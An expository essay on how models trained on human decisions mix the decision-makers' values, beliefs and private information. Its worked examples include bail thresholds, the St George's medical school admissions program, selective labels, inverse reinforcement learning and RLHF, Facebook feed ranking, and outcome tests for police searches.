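# Separating values from information in models trained on human decisions

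## What a single decision can and cannot reveal

Many artificial intelligence systems learn from records of what people decided, such as whom a bail judge released, which applicants a recruiter called back, or which of two chatbot answers a paid rater preferred. The person whose decisions or ratings go into the training data is the demonstrator. Designers usually want a model to learn the demonstrator's good judgement, but the data record only the decision, which depends on the demonstrator's values, beliefs and private information. Values are how good or bad the demonstrator finds each outcome. Beliefs are the probabilities the demonstrator assigns to those outcomes, accurate or not. Private information is facts the demonstrator used that are not in the data.

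Economists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. An employer who rejects minority applicants may dislike them, or may expect them to do the job less well, and that expectation may be right or wrong. The rejection looks the same in every case, so it doesn't reveal the employer's reason. Much of the vocabulary for the problem in AI comes from economists' attempts to distinguish these reasons.

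### The threshold for acting

The simplest model of such a decision comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their answer. Treating a sick patient brings a net benefit, B, which is the difference between how that patient fares with treatment and without it. Treating a healthy patient does a net harm, H. A doctor who puts the probability of disease at p should therefore treat when the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm:

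p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + H) ≥ H. The doctor should treat whenever p is at least

t = H / (B + H)

and t is the threshold. Only the ratio of B to H matters.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. B is how bad it is to release someone who goes on to commit a crime, and H is how bad it is to jail someone who would not have. A judge with a threshold of 25% treats the first mistake as three times as bad as the second, and a judge with a threshold of 15% treats it as nearly six times as bad.

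So p reflects what the judge believes, while t reflects what the judge values. Crime statistics can correct p, but they have no bearing on how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, therefore call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. They attribute part of the disagreement between judges to this choice. Severe judges accept more needless detentions to avoid bad releases, while lenient judges accept more bad releases to avoid needless detentions, and neither is necessarily mistaken. The review also cites evidence that ideology can distort how judges evaluate evidence, in which case their values affect p as well as t.

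### Three judges and one record

Nolan and Sutton are both up for bail. Nolan lives on the north side of the city and Sutton on the south side, a difference that stands in for race, sex or any other group membership. Based on the facts in their files, each has a 20% chance of committing a crime if released. Three judges consider the pair independently, and all three release Nolan and detain Sutton.

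Judge A correctly accepts the 20% risk estimate for both defendants, but detains people from the south side at a risk of 15% and people from the north side only at 25%. Judge A therefore detains Sutton, who is from the south side, and releases Nolan, who is from the north side.

Judge B applies a 25% threshold to everyone, but wrongly believes that people from the south side are more dangerous than their files suggest, and so puts Sutton's risk at 30%.

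Judge C also applies 25% to everyone, but has noticed something about Sutton that is not in the file, such as a threat muttered in the corridor. Judge C correctly concludes that this raises Sutton's risk to 30%.

The court's database now holds three identical pairs of entries. To tell the judges apart, someone has to change what they know and observe what they decide next. One way is to give each judge accurate risk figures to correct any false beliefs. Another is to withhold the unrecorded fact from the judge.

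| Judge | Nolan: believed risk and threshold | Sutton: believed risk and threshold | Sutton, once false beliefs are gone | Sutton, once the unrecorded fact is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 25% | 20%, 15% | Detained | Detained |
| B | 20%, 25% | 30%, 25% | Released | Detained |
| C | 20%, 25% | 30%, 25% | Detained | Released |

Given accurate figures, Judge B lowers the estimate to 20%, below the 25% threshold, and releases Sutton. The accurate figures don't affect Judge A, who already had the right figure, or Judge C, whose 30% was correct. Hiding the corridor threat leaves Judge C with the file's 20%, and this time Judge C releases Sutton. Judge A detains Sutton in every version.

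### More cases and missing outcomes

Increasing the number of cases from two to a million would not necessarily separate a judge's values from their beliefs about risk. Suppose Judge A detains people from the south side whenever their recorded risk is 15% or more. Judge B mentally adds ten percentage points to the recorded risk of everyone from the south side, then detains those at 25% or more. Given the same south-side cases, the two judges would have identical records.

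Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and no number of recorded choices can determine whether a judge is an A or a B. Judge C is a little easier to spot if only some south-side defendants make threats, because C would then detain some people and release others with equivalent files. But an observer could just as easily attribute the difference to mood. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, a human prediction depends on the recorded facts, case-specific facts that an algorithm never receives, and noise such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. An observer who sees only the file cannot distinguish the effect of the unrecorded facts from the effect of noise.

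Outcomes ought to help, because defendants like Sutton would offend 30% of the time in Judge C's court and 20% of the time in the courts of A and B. But Sutton is in jail, so nobody will ever learn what Sutton would have done outside it. Such data have selective labels, meaning that the outcome appears only when the demonstrator chose a particular option. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and recalls meeting the problem while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment data showed who was right when a loan officer had approved an application that the AI system would have refused, but when the officer had refused one that the system would have approved, there was no repayment to check.

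When an outcome is recorded only if a human made a particular decision, a model trained on those records estimates a different probability from the one its designers want. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) writes the designers' target as P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given recorded facts X. The training data instead yield P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability among people for whom the human made the decision that allows the outcome to be observed (D = 1).

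In a hypothetical group of a hundred defendants, every file implies a 20% risk of offending. Fifty of them have an unrecorded warning sign and a true risk of 30%, while the other fifty lack it and have a true risk of 10%. Judge C detains the first fifty and releases the rest. Among the people released, 10% offend, so a model fitted to their outcomes will give every such file a 10% risk, half the true average. The sample of released defendants becomes more misleading as the judge's private information improves.

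The usual way around this problem is to assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to risk, and that everyone had some chance of release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under assumptions of this kind, but only partial ones when the judge observes more than the algorithm does. Judge C violates the first assumption by detecting differences in risk that the recorded facts don't capture. The 2018 paper on expert consistency challenges the second, since the law may make some offenders ineligible for bail.

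The record may not show what the judge decided. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge often sets bail, so an entry reading "detained" may mean that the defendant couldn't pay. Judges may also have aims other than preventing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give retribution and deterrence as examples at sentencing. An observer who leaves those aims out will misread the judge's prediction of risk, which they call the omitted payoff problem.

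### Prejudice, prediction and error

Judge A shows what economists call taste-based discrimination, which is different treatment that comes from a preference about the group itself. Gary Becker introduced the concept in 1957, and in his *Nobel Lecture* he recalled using "discrimination coefficients" to organise the study of prejudice and hostility. In the basic model in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022), a survey of the field, employers lose some satisfaction with each Black worker they hire, although Black and white workers are equally productive. In a threshold model, such a preference appears as a different bar for each group, as in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019).

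The label reveals less about Judge A's motive than it seems to. The judge might despise people from the south side, or might think that crimes there harm poorer neighbours and deserve more effort to prevent. Either attitude would lower the threshold to 15%, so the threshold reveals only the weighting.

Statistical discrimination needs no hostility. The decision-maker cares about some hidden quality, such as productivity or risk, and uses group membership to predict it. Edmund Phelps gave the standard account in 1972. An employer sees a worker's test score, knows that the score is an imperfect guide, and so forms an estimate partway between the score and the average for the worker's group:

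estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w equals the variance of true ability within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's error. A perfect test has w = 1, so the group average doesn't affect the estimate. With w = 0.5 and a score of 80, a worker from a group averaging 70 gets an estimate of 75, and a worker from a group averaging 60 gets 70. Fang and Moro (2010) explain in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that the groups can also have the same average and differ only in how informative the test is. If both average 60 but w is 0.5 for one group and 0.25 for the other, the same score of 80 produces estimates of 70 and 65. For scores below 60, the group with the lower w gets the higher estimate, and the average estimate across all workers is the same for both groups.

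Phelps started with an existing difference between groups. In 1973, Kenneth Arrow showed how employers' expectations could create one. If employers expect few members of a group to have acquired a skill, they give less credit to signs of it, fewer members find the training worthwhile, and the expectation comes true. Onuchic describes later versions in which two initially identical groups end up in different situations, each of which confirms what employers expect of that group. In such a model, the employers' beliefs are accurate, but they also help cause the gap.

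Theories in this tradition mostly assumed that decision-makers' beliefs were correct. Bohren and colleagues distinguish inaccurate statistical discrimination, in which the decision-maker predicts from group membership and gets the prediction wrong, because of either a stereotype or a lack of information. Judge B discriminates in this way, so a researcher who assumes that Judge B's beliefs are accurate will find a lower bar for the south side and report a prejudice that is not there. Many of the standard tests for bias can produce the same error.

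Judge C is harder to classify. A threat in the corridor is a fact about Sutton, so a judge who acts on it is not discriminating by group. But if such threats are more common among defendants from the south side, the database will show a gap between the two sides of town that the information in the files does not account for. If the fact missing from the file were instead Sutton's address, and living on the south side really did raise the risk to 30%, Judge C's decision would be a standard case of accurate statistical discrimination.

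Each source calls for a different remedy. In *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that brings computing researchers together, sets out the options for decisions such as loans and hiring. Competition reduces taste-based discrimination because indulging a prejudice costs employers money. Onuchic notes that this pressure weakens when job search is slow and costly. Judge A faces no such competition. Better information about individuals reduces statistical discrimination, some forms of which US law permits. Bohren and colleagues suggest correcting inaccurate beliefs by supplying the right figures.

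### Three ways to learn from choices

Imitation learning trains a model to predict what the demonstrator would do and then do the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions, without assuming the actions were good. Language models begin this way, by learning to predict the next word in human text. A model trained to imitate any of the three judges would learn to release Nolan and detain Sutton. It does not store values, beliefs and facts separately, so it cannot keep one and discard another.

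Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to find a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would make a demonstrator's choices sensible. A model can then pursue that reward in situations the demonstrator never faced. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, inferring how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The inference depends on an assumption about travellers' beliefs, because drivers who avoid a bridge because they wrongly think it is always jammed make the same choice as drivers who dislike bridges.

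People are not perfectly consistent, so IRL usually assumes noisily rational choice. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(V(a) / σ) / Σ exp(V(a′) / σ)

The sum runs over all the options a′, and σ sets the amount of noise. When σ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best option, and when it is very large, the choice is close to random. Rawat and Rust point out that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people choose perfectly but respond to influences the observer cannot see, which treats the noise as information only the chooser has rather than as error.

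The three judges remain indistinguishable even when their decisions are noisy. For a judge, the value of detaining minus the value of releasing is p × B − (1 − p) × H, which equals (B + H) × (p − t). Because the units of value are arbitrary, we can set B + H to 1. The difference in value is then p − t, the gap between the judge's belief and threshold. For Sutton, that gap is five points for all three judges (20 minus 15 for Judge A, 30 minus 25 for Judges B and C). For Nolan, it is minus five points for all three. With σ at 0.05, each judge detains Sutton 73% of the time and Nolan 27% of the time. Any other belief five points above its threshold would fit Sutton's case equally well.

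An outside assumption can help separate values from beliefs. If the observer knows the demonstrator's beliefs, or can safely treat them as accurate, the observer can infer the threshold from the choices. Knowing the values can likewise help the observer infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server wants only to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, researchers can infer what players believe about their chances from the direction of their serves. Without assumptions of this kind, behaviour provably does not determine values.

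Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces demonstrations with comparisons. It suits tasks that people find easier to judge than to specify, such as scrambling an egg, for which Christiano and colleagues observed in 2017 that nobody has a ready-made reward function. People look at two outputs from a model and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function to those picks, typically using the noisily rational formula with two options, so that a larger difference in reward makes people more likely to pick the higher-reward output. They then train the model to produce outputs that score highly. Like any other decision, a rater's pick can rest on a false belief. If someone prefers an answer because it contains a medical claim they wrongly believe, their pick rewards the claim, and the fitted reward function encodes the mistake as a preference.

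### What a model should take from each judge

A developer who trains a bail model on one of these records usually will not know which judge it came from, and the right correction depends on the judge. Judge B's extra ten points are an error, and the model should drop them. Judge C's knowledge is worth having, but a model that imitates the decisions cannot get it from the file. It can learn only that defendants from the south side are jailed more often, and it will apply that pattern to people who never threatened anyone. Keeping the information means recording the threat and giving it to the model as an input. Equalising detention rates between the two sides of town would fix Judge A's and Judge B's records but discard what Judge C knew.

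A model should adopt the judges' values only if its users want them. Few courts would knowingly endorse Judge A's double standard, but the 25% threshold that Judges B and C apply to everyone is also a value, and nothing in the data shows that it is the right one. A legislature that considered one bad release as harmful as ten needless detentions would want a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. It could still use everything Judge C knows about who is dangerous, but only if someone had separated that knowledge from the threshold.

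## Programs that copy past choices: medical school admissions and social media feeds

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a computer program to screen applicants. The school received about 2,500 applications a year, and Franglen and the other assessors rejected three-quarters of them without an interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies by applying the same rules to every applicant.

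The program was designed to reproduce the selectors' choices, not to predict who would become a good doctor. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, investigated the program and reported in 1988. According to passages from the report quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusted the program until it mimicked them, which was imitation learning done by hand.

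In 1979 the school had both the program and human assessors grade the same applicants. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial by Lowry and Macpherson in the *British Medical Journal*, reports a 90–95% correlation between the program's scores and the assessors' gradings. IEEE Spectrum reports that the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time, which is a different measure. The result satisfied the school, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

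The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Lower scores were better. A non-European name added 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect by chance in November 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator was entering applications. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier recalls asking the administrator to enter one candidate as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and then as a non-white woman, which gave 37, a gap equal to the two penalties combined. The candidate would get an interview as a white man but not as a non-white woman. Franglen then came in and, when Collier told him the program was illegal, replied that it used to be worse.

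Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, went to the Commission, which concluded that the school had discriminated illegally and that the program had replicated what the selectors were already doing. Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), a minister told Parliament four days after the finding was published that the school accepted it and had revised its admissions procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

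The 1979 trial could hardly have exposed the problem. If the number of interviews was fixed, unfairly refusing 60 people meant interviewing 60 others in their place, which changed 120 of 2,000 decisions. That is 6%, about as much disagreement with the selectors as the school had already accepted. The intake didn't look suspicious either. About 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and nobody knew the proportion among applicants.

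### What the fifteen points could mean

The program made it possible to measure exactly how much a name counted, by changing the name and running the application again. It could not show why the name counted. Let s be an applicant's score from everything else on the form, with N = 1 for a non-European name and F = 1 for a woman, and let c be the highest score that still earns an interview. The program's rule was to interview when

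s + 15N + 3F ≤ c

which is the same rule as

s ≤ c − 15N − 3F

The selectors may have expected applicants with non-European names to do worse and marked them down for it, like Judge B in the bail example. Or they may have expected the same performance from everyone but held some applicants to a stricter threshold, like Judge A. A program that copies their choices would be the same in either case.

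Accounts from people at the school do not settle the question either. Collier blames racist and sexist staff, which suggests taste. But he also recalls colleagues warning, after he had gone to the Commission, that poor-quality minority students would now overrun the school. That warning, however hostile, is a claim about ability. Lowry and Macpherson mention other beliefs that might motivate discrimination in medicine, such as that women are more likely to want time off for their families, or that some overseas doctors speak poor English. They reject the language explanation for St George's because everyone who applied on the national form would have had a good command of English. A selector who relied on that belief would have been making Judge B's mistake. The point about family leave mixes belief and value, since even with an accurate forecast of time off, a selector must still decide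 how much it should count against an applicant.

Private information, like Judge C's corridor threat, could have produced the same weights. Suppose the selectors marked applicants down for something in their references that the program did not record, and it appeared more often in applications from people with non-European names. Franglen's adjustments would then have added its effect to the weight on the name. This is a guess, but it fits the weights as well as the other explanations do.

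Examining the program more closely would not have helped. Accurate figures might have changed the selectors' minds, but the program had no beliefs for them to correct. After it took over the screening, it kept applying the penalties whether or not the selectors' reasons for them still held.

### Why a copy can outperform the original

Franglen was right that a program could be more consistent than a panel, and consistency alone can make a copy more accurate than the person it copies. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) by fitting simple formulas to the judgements of clinical psychologists who used personality-test results to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Most of the formulas were right more often than the psychologists they imitated. Robyn Dawes, who applied the idea to university admissions, called it bootstrapping.

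A formula that copies a judge's past choices can be more accurate than the judge because some of the judge's error is random. Suppose a selector marks applications out of 100, with higher marks being better. Depending on mood, the selector gives each applicant six points too many or six too few, and always takes ten points off for a non-European name. In a formula fitted to thousands of these marks, the mood errors largely cancel out, but the ten-point penalty remains because it is in every mark for that group.

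The usual measure of accuracy here is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the mark and what the applicant deserved. The formula reduces this error from 36 to zero for applicants with European names and from 136 to 100 for the others. The 36 it removes came from mood, and the remaining 100 comes from the penalty. The formula is therefore more accurate for both groups but still applies the full penalty.

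Whether applicants notice an improvement depends on how close they are to the pass mark, here set at 65.

| Deserved mark and name | Selector's marks | Selector offers an interview | Formula's mark | Formula offers an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, European | 64 or 76 | Half the time | 70 | Always |
| 70, non-European | 54 or 66 | Half the time | 60 | Never |
| 80, European | 74 or 86 | Always | 80 | Always |
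| 80, non-European | 64 or 76 | Half the time | 70 | Always |

Among applicants who deserve a 70, the selector's moods hid the penalty, so penalized applicants had the same chances as the others, but the formula excludes them all. Among those who deserve an 80, the formula removes a gap that the selector had created. A developer therefore cannot assume that reducing noise will reduce discrimination, or that it will increase it.

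Bootstrapping can also discard useful information. Some of what looks like mood may be the selector responding to something real that the formula leaves out, such as an unusually warm letter from a teacher, and averaging removes that along with the error. The copy outperforms the selector only if removing the error helps more than losing the information hurts. The same tradeoff arises below with bail judges in New York and with models that have less information than their demonstrators.

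### Learning from decisions and learning from results

A developer who distrusts the decision-makers could ignore their choices and train a model on what happened afterwards, such as exam results or whether a search found anything. Those results exist only for the people who were chosen, so the decision-makers' bias can still affect the model. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that, under certain conditions, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more the resulting model favours that group.

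Their main example is a police officer deciding whom to search. The officer sees recorded facts X, such as age and location, and unrecorded facts U, such as nervous behaviour. R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones, and Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband. A search costs the officer c, finding something is worth 1, and a biased officer gets an extra payoff τ from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches when

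P(Y = 1 | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR

which means a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. A data scientist then trains a model on the records, which contain X and R but not U.

Suppose a hundred Black pedestrians have identical recorded facts. Based on what the officer can see, 25 of them have a 10% chance of carrying contraband, 25 have a 20% chance, 25 have a 30% chance and 25 have a 40% chance, so the average is 25%. The officer's threshold for white pedestrians is 25%. The table shows what three models would learn about these hundred pedestrians as the officer becomes more biased.

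| Officer's threshold for the group | Chance of a search, for a model that copies the officer | Chance of contraband, for a model trained only on searches | Chance of contraband, for a model that counts everyone unsearched as carrying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no bias) | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| 15% | 75% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The model that copies the officer inherits the bias, as the St George's program did. The model that fills in missing results with zeros, a common practice in some medical applications, also inherits it, because a biased officer finds more contraband in the group just by searching more of its members.

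The model trained only on searches goes the other way. An unbiased officer searches just the people at 30% and 40%, so the model overestimates the group's risk at 35%. As the threshold drops, the officer adds people with lower risks and the estimate falls. In general, the model's estimate is

μ + E[u | u ≥ c − τR − μ]

where μ is the average risk given the recorded facts and u is how far the unrecorded facts move a person above or below it. A larger τ lowers the cut-off, which brings down the average of everything above it. White pedestrians with the same spread of risks would still get an estimate of 35%. The model would therefore rate them as more dangerous than Black pedestrians, although the two groups are identical.

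The result also holds when bias produces fewer records. A hiring manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires fewer of them, but those hired are unusually good, so a model trained on employees' performance will predict better performance from Black applicants. If Franglen had trained the program on exam results, the students who had overcome a 15-point penalty might have raised the predictions for later applicants with names like theirs. The hiring model's errors help the group the manager disfavoured, but Rambachan and Roth point out that its predictions become less accurate as the manager becomes more biased.

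Reversal requires officers to act on information that the model's data lacks. If they acted only on recorded facts, they would treat everyone with the same recorded facts alike, u would be zero, and the threshold could not change the estimate. Reversal also requires honest results, so it would not hold if officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored it on white ones. Leaving race out of the model can also change the direction of the effect, depending on how well the other recorded facts predict race, but a limited amount of random noise in officers' judgement does not.

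Rambachan and Roth tried this on records from New York's stop, question and frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which covered over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the stops that led to a search and used half of them to build a predictor of contraband that included the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then applied it to the other half and deleted the searches whose predicted chance of finding contraband fell below a chosen threshold, as if the officer had never made them. By setting different thresholds for Black and white pedestrians, they could vary how biased the simulated officers were while always keeping half the searches. Finally, they trained new models without the stated reasons, which now represented the officer's private information.

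As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on the remaining search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the models that copied the decision or filled in zeros placed more. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works on realistic data. It does not measure how biased New York's officers were, because Rambachan and Roth added the simulated bias to whatever had shaped the original searches.

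A developer can use this to stop a model from copying a demonstrator's threshold, but not to learn what the threshold reflects. Rambachan and Roth note that τ could come from a preference, a cost or a misperception. A model trained on the results of searches also still overestimates everyone's risk unless the officer searched everybody. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the model's predictions are fair.

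### Clicks and second thoughts

A social media feed often has no later result to train on. A platform wants to show people what they like, and its main evidence is what they click. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that predicting behaviour is the wrong goal in such cases, because designers want to infer a mental state that only partly determines the behaviour. They compare the task to sonar, which measures how long an echo takes to return and uses physics to convert that time into a distance. Designers would similarly need psychology to infer preferences from clicks.

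One example is an imaginary smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has been buying small bags of Doritos to avoid eating too many. The pantry detects that the bags are gone and orders bigger ones. Its predictions are very accurate, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

The same expert's judgement can also vary. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, yet Kleinberg and colleagues know of no program that automates medical judgement and takes fatigue into account. Most developers don't record how long the radiologist had been working. Baseball umpires call strikes in a rough oval that is shorter and wider than the rectangle in the rule book, and a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval. These errors are systematic, so bootstrapping would keep them. The noisily rational formula doesn't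 remove them either, because it assumes that people's mistakes are random departures from what they value.

In *Automating Automaticity* (2022), Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan looked for the effect in two of Facebook's ranking systems. Kleinberg and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, describe the comparison. Feed orders posts from a user's existing friends by how likely the user is to engage with them. People You May Know suggests new friends by how likely the user is to connect with them. People scroll through posts quickly but choose friends with more thought, so if snap decisions are more prejudiced than considered ones, Feed should have learned more prejudice than People You May Know.

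In the United States, Facebook's Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and posts by white friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts much lower for Hindu users. The gaps remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. Users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. People You May Know did not show the same pattern. In a separate laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender system, time pressure seemed to increase the bias in people's choices.

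The Facebook comparison alone would be weak evidence about speed, because the two systems also differ in what they rank and what data they use. The laboratory experiment is more convincing because it changed the time pressure directly. The survey answers are harder to interpret, because someone who prefers posts from their own group may not want to tell a researcher so. In that case, Feed's ranking would reflect a real preference that the survey did not record.

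### Whose reflection counts

Inferring preferences from clicks requires a theory of how preferences produce clicks, and that theory may be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end or commenting on it. Suppose users click on posts from their own group 12 percentage points more often than on other posts, but comment on them only 6 points more often. If comments are half as automatic as clicks and the gap shrinks linearly as actions become less automatic, it would reach zero for a fully deliberate choice. Users would then have no preference for their own group, and the whole gap would be habit. If the gap instead levels off at 5 points, nearly half of the 12-point gap in clicks reflects a preference. We cannot tell which is true from any amount of data on clicks and comments, because neither is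 a fully deliberate choice.

Kleinberg and colleagues concede most of this. They write that the mathematical models such work needs are mostly lacking, and that no methods exist for combining them with machine learning. They argue that a rough correction can still be useful. Search engines improved their rankings by allowing for people's tendency to click on whatever is near the top of the page, though nobody has a full theory of what a searcher wants. A platform could also survey a small sample of users about what they are glad to have seen, then apply the answers to similar users and posts. This replaces some of the theory with data, but the platform still has to trust what people say about themselves.

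The method also involves a choice of values. Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. That standard is appealing for someone trying to eat fewer Doritos, but less obviously right for experts, whose practised snap judgements can be better than their considered ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. It also removes only prejudices that people would disown on reflection. According to Collier, a senior committee at St George's reviewed the admissions program and saw nothing wrong with it before the school formally adopted it.

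## Police searches and the test of comparing success rates

A police officer who searches a car knows within minutes whether the search has turned up contraband, such as drugs or a weapon. Gary Becker proposed using the results of such decisions to detect prejudice. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion than another, the least suspicious people they search in that group should carry contraband less often than their counterparts in the other group. Economists call comparing success rates across groups the outcome test, and for police searches the success rate is called the hit rate.

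The benchmark test, the main alternative to the outcome test, compares how often officers search each group. A higher search rate for Black drivers could come from prejudice or from something officers noticed but didn't write down, such as nervousness. The outcome test seems to avoid this problem, because whatever an officer noticed should affect how often the search succeeds. But Becker's reasoning applies to the marginal search, the one made on the weakest evidence the officer will accept, and police records give only the average success rate across all searches.

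### Maryland's Interstate 95

In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) argued that drivers' own behaviour makes the average and the marginal search equally successful. Their data came from records that the Maryland State Police had to keep after settling a racial profiling lawsuit filed by the American Civil Liberties Union. From January 1995 to September 1996, 80% of the motorists the police searched on Interstate 95 were African American, compared with 18% of the motorists on the road.

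Knowles and colleagues examined 1,590 searches on that road between 1995 and 1999. Officers found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers, 32% for white drivers and 11% for Hispanic drivers. The gap between Black and white drivers could have been chance, but the rate for Hispanic drivers was too low to be chance, even though the police had searched only 97 of them. The researchers concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers and with prejudice against Hispanic drivers. They added that the few Hispanic drivers caught with drugs tended to have large amounts, which might have made those searches more valuable to the police.

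The argument for comparing averages treats a search as a game between drivers and police. A driver gains u by carrying contraband without being caught and loses j if an officer searches the car. If officers search drivers of this type with probability γ, the driver is indifferent about carrying when

(1 − γ) × u − γ × j = 0, or γ = u / (u + j)

If officers searched a type of driver less often than this, every driver of that type would carry contraband, and officers would want to search them all. If officers searched more often, none would carry any, and searching would be pointless. If a find is worth 1 and a search costs t, officers will search some drivers of a type and not others only when the chance of a find is t. In equilibrium, drivers of every type therefore carry contraband with probability t, and the average search succeeds as often as the marginal one. A lower hit rate for one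 group would mean that officers acted as if searching that group cost them less, which is how the model represents prejudice.

Suppose drivers from the north side of town have u = 1 and j = 9, while drivers from the south side have u = 2 and j = 8. Unprejudiced officers would search 10% of north-side drivers and 20% of south-side drivers, and would find contraband in the same share of searches for both groups. A model trained to predict searches would learn to search south-side drivers twice as often, even though they are no more likely to carry contraband. Knowles and colleagues call this outcome efficient but unfair, because innocent drivers from one group are searched more often.

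The argument depends on drivers knowing how likely the police are to search them and adjusting their behaviour. If they don't adjust, unprejudiced officers equalise only the marginal hit rates, according to an appendix to the 1999 working paper. There is also evidence against the equilibrium, in which all drivers of the same race are equally likely to have contraband. *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches* (Shea, 2023) points out that hit rates vary between officers in Nashville, which would not happen in that equilibrium.

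The Maryland result also depends on which roads are included. *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) reproduced it for Interstate 95, which accounted for about a third of the state police's recorded searches. Across all of Maryland in the same years, the hit rates were 35% for white drivers, 29% for Black drivers and 10% for Hispanic drivers, which would indicate prejudice against both minorities under the original test. The police may have changed their behaviour on the one road the lawsuit was about. Where they searched explains part of the gap between Black and white drivers. In data running to 2006, adjusting for location reduced that gap from 9.8 percentage points to 7.7.

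Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defended the approach with further evidence from Maryland. But Dharmapala and Ross, in a follow-up also called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, changed the model to allow for offenders the police never see and for offences of different severity. With those changes, the Interstate 95 data are equally consistent with prejudice against Black men and with no prejudice.

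### Average searches and marginal searches

Without the equilibrium, the outcome test can fail in both directions. Suppose police stop 1,000 drivers from each side of town, and 900 on each side have a 1% chance of carrying contraband. The other 100 on each side have a 20% chance if they come from the south side and a 60% chance if they come from the north side. If officers apply a single standard and search anyone whose risk is at least 10%, they search all 200 of these higher-risk drivers.

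In a town with a double standard, officers search south-side drivers whose risk is at least 10%, but search north-side drivers only if their risk is at least 25%. Of the remaining 100 drivers on each side, 50 have a 15% risk. The other 50 have a 45% risk on the south side and a 30% risk on the north side.

| Town | Drivers | Threshold | Risk of those searched | Search rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
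| Single standard | South side | 10% | All 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Single standard | North side | 10% | All 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Double standard | South side | 10% | Half 15%, half 45% | 10% | 30% |
| Double standard | North side | 25% | All 30% | 5% | 30% |

The outcome test would wrongly find prejudice against south-side drivers in the unprejudiced town, because their hit rate is a third of the north side's. It would miss the prejudice in the other town, where officers search south-side drivers with a 15% risk but not north-side drivers with the same risk. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. It arises because most searches involve people well above the threshold, and how far above depends on the mix of drivers as well as on the officers' standards.

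In the single-standard town, we couldn't determine the threshold even if we knew every driver's exact risk. No south-side driver has a risk between 1% and 20%, so officers would leave the same records whether their threshold for that side was 5% or 10%.

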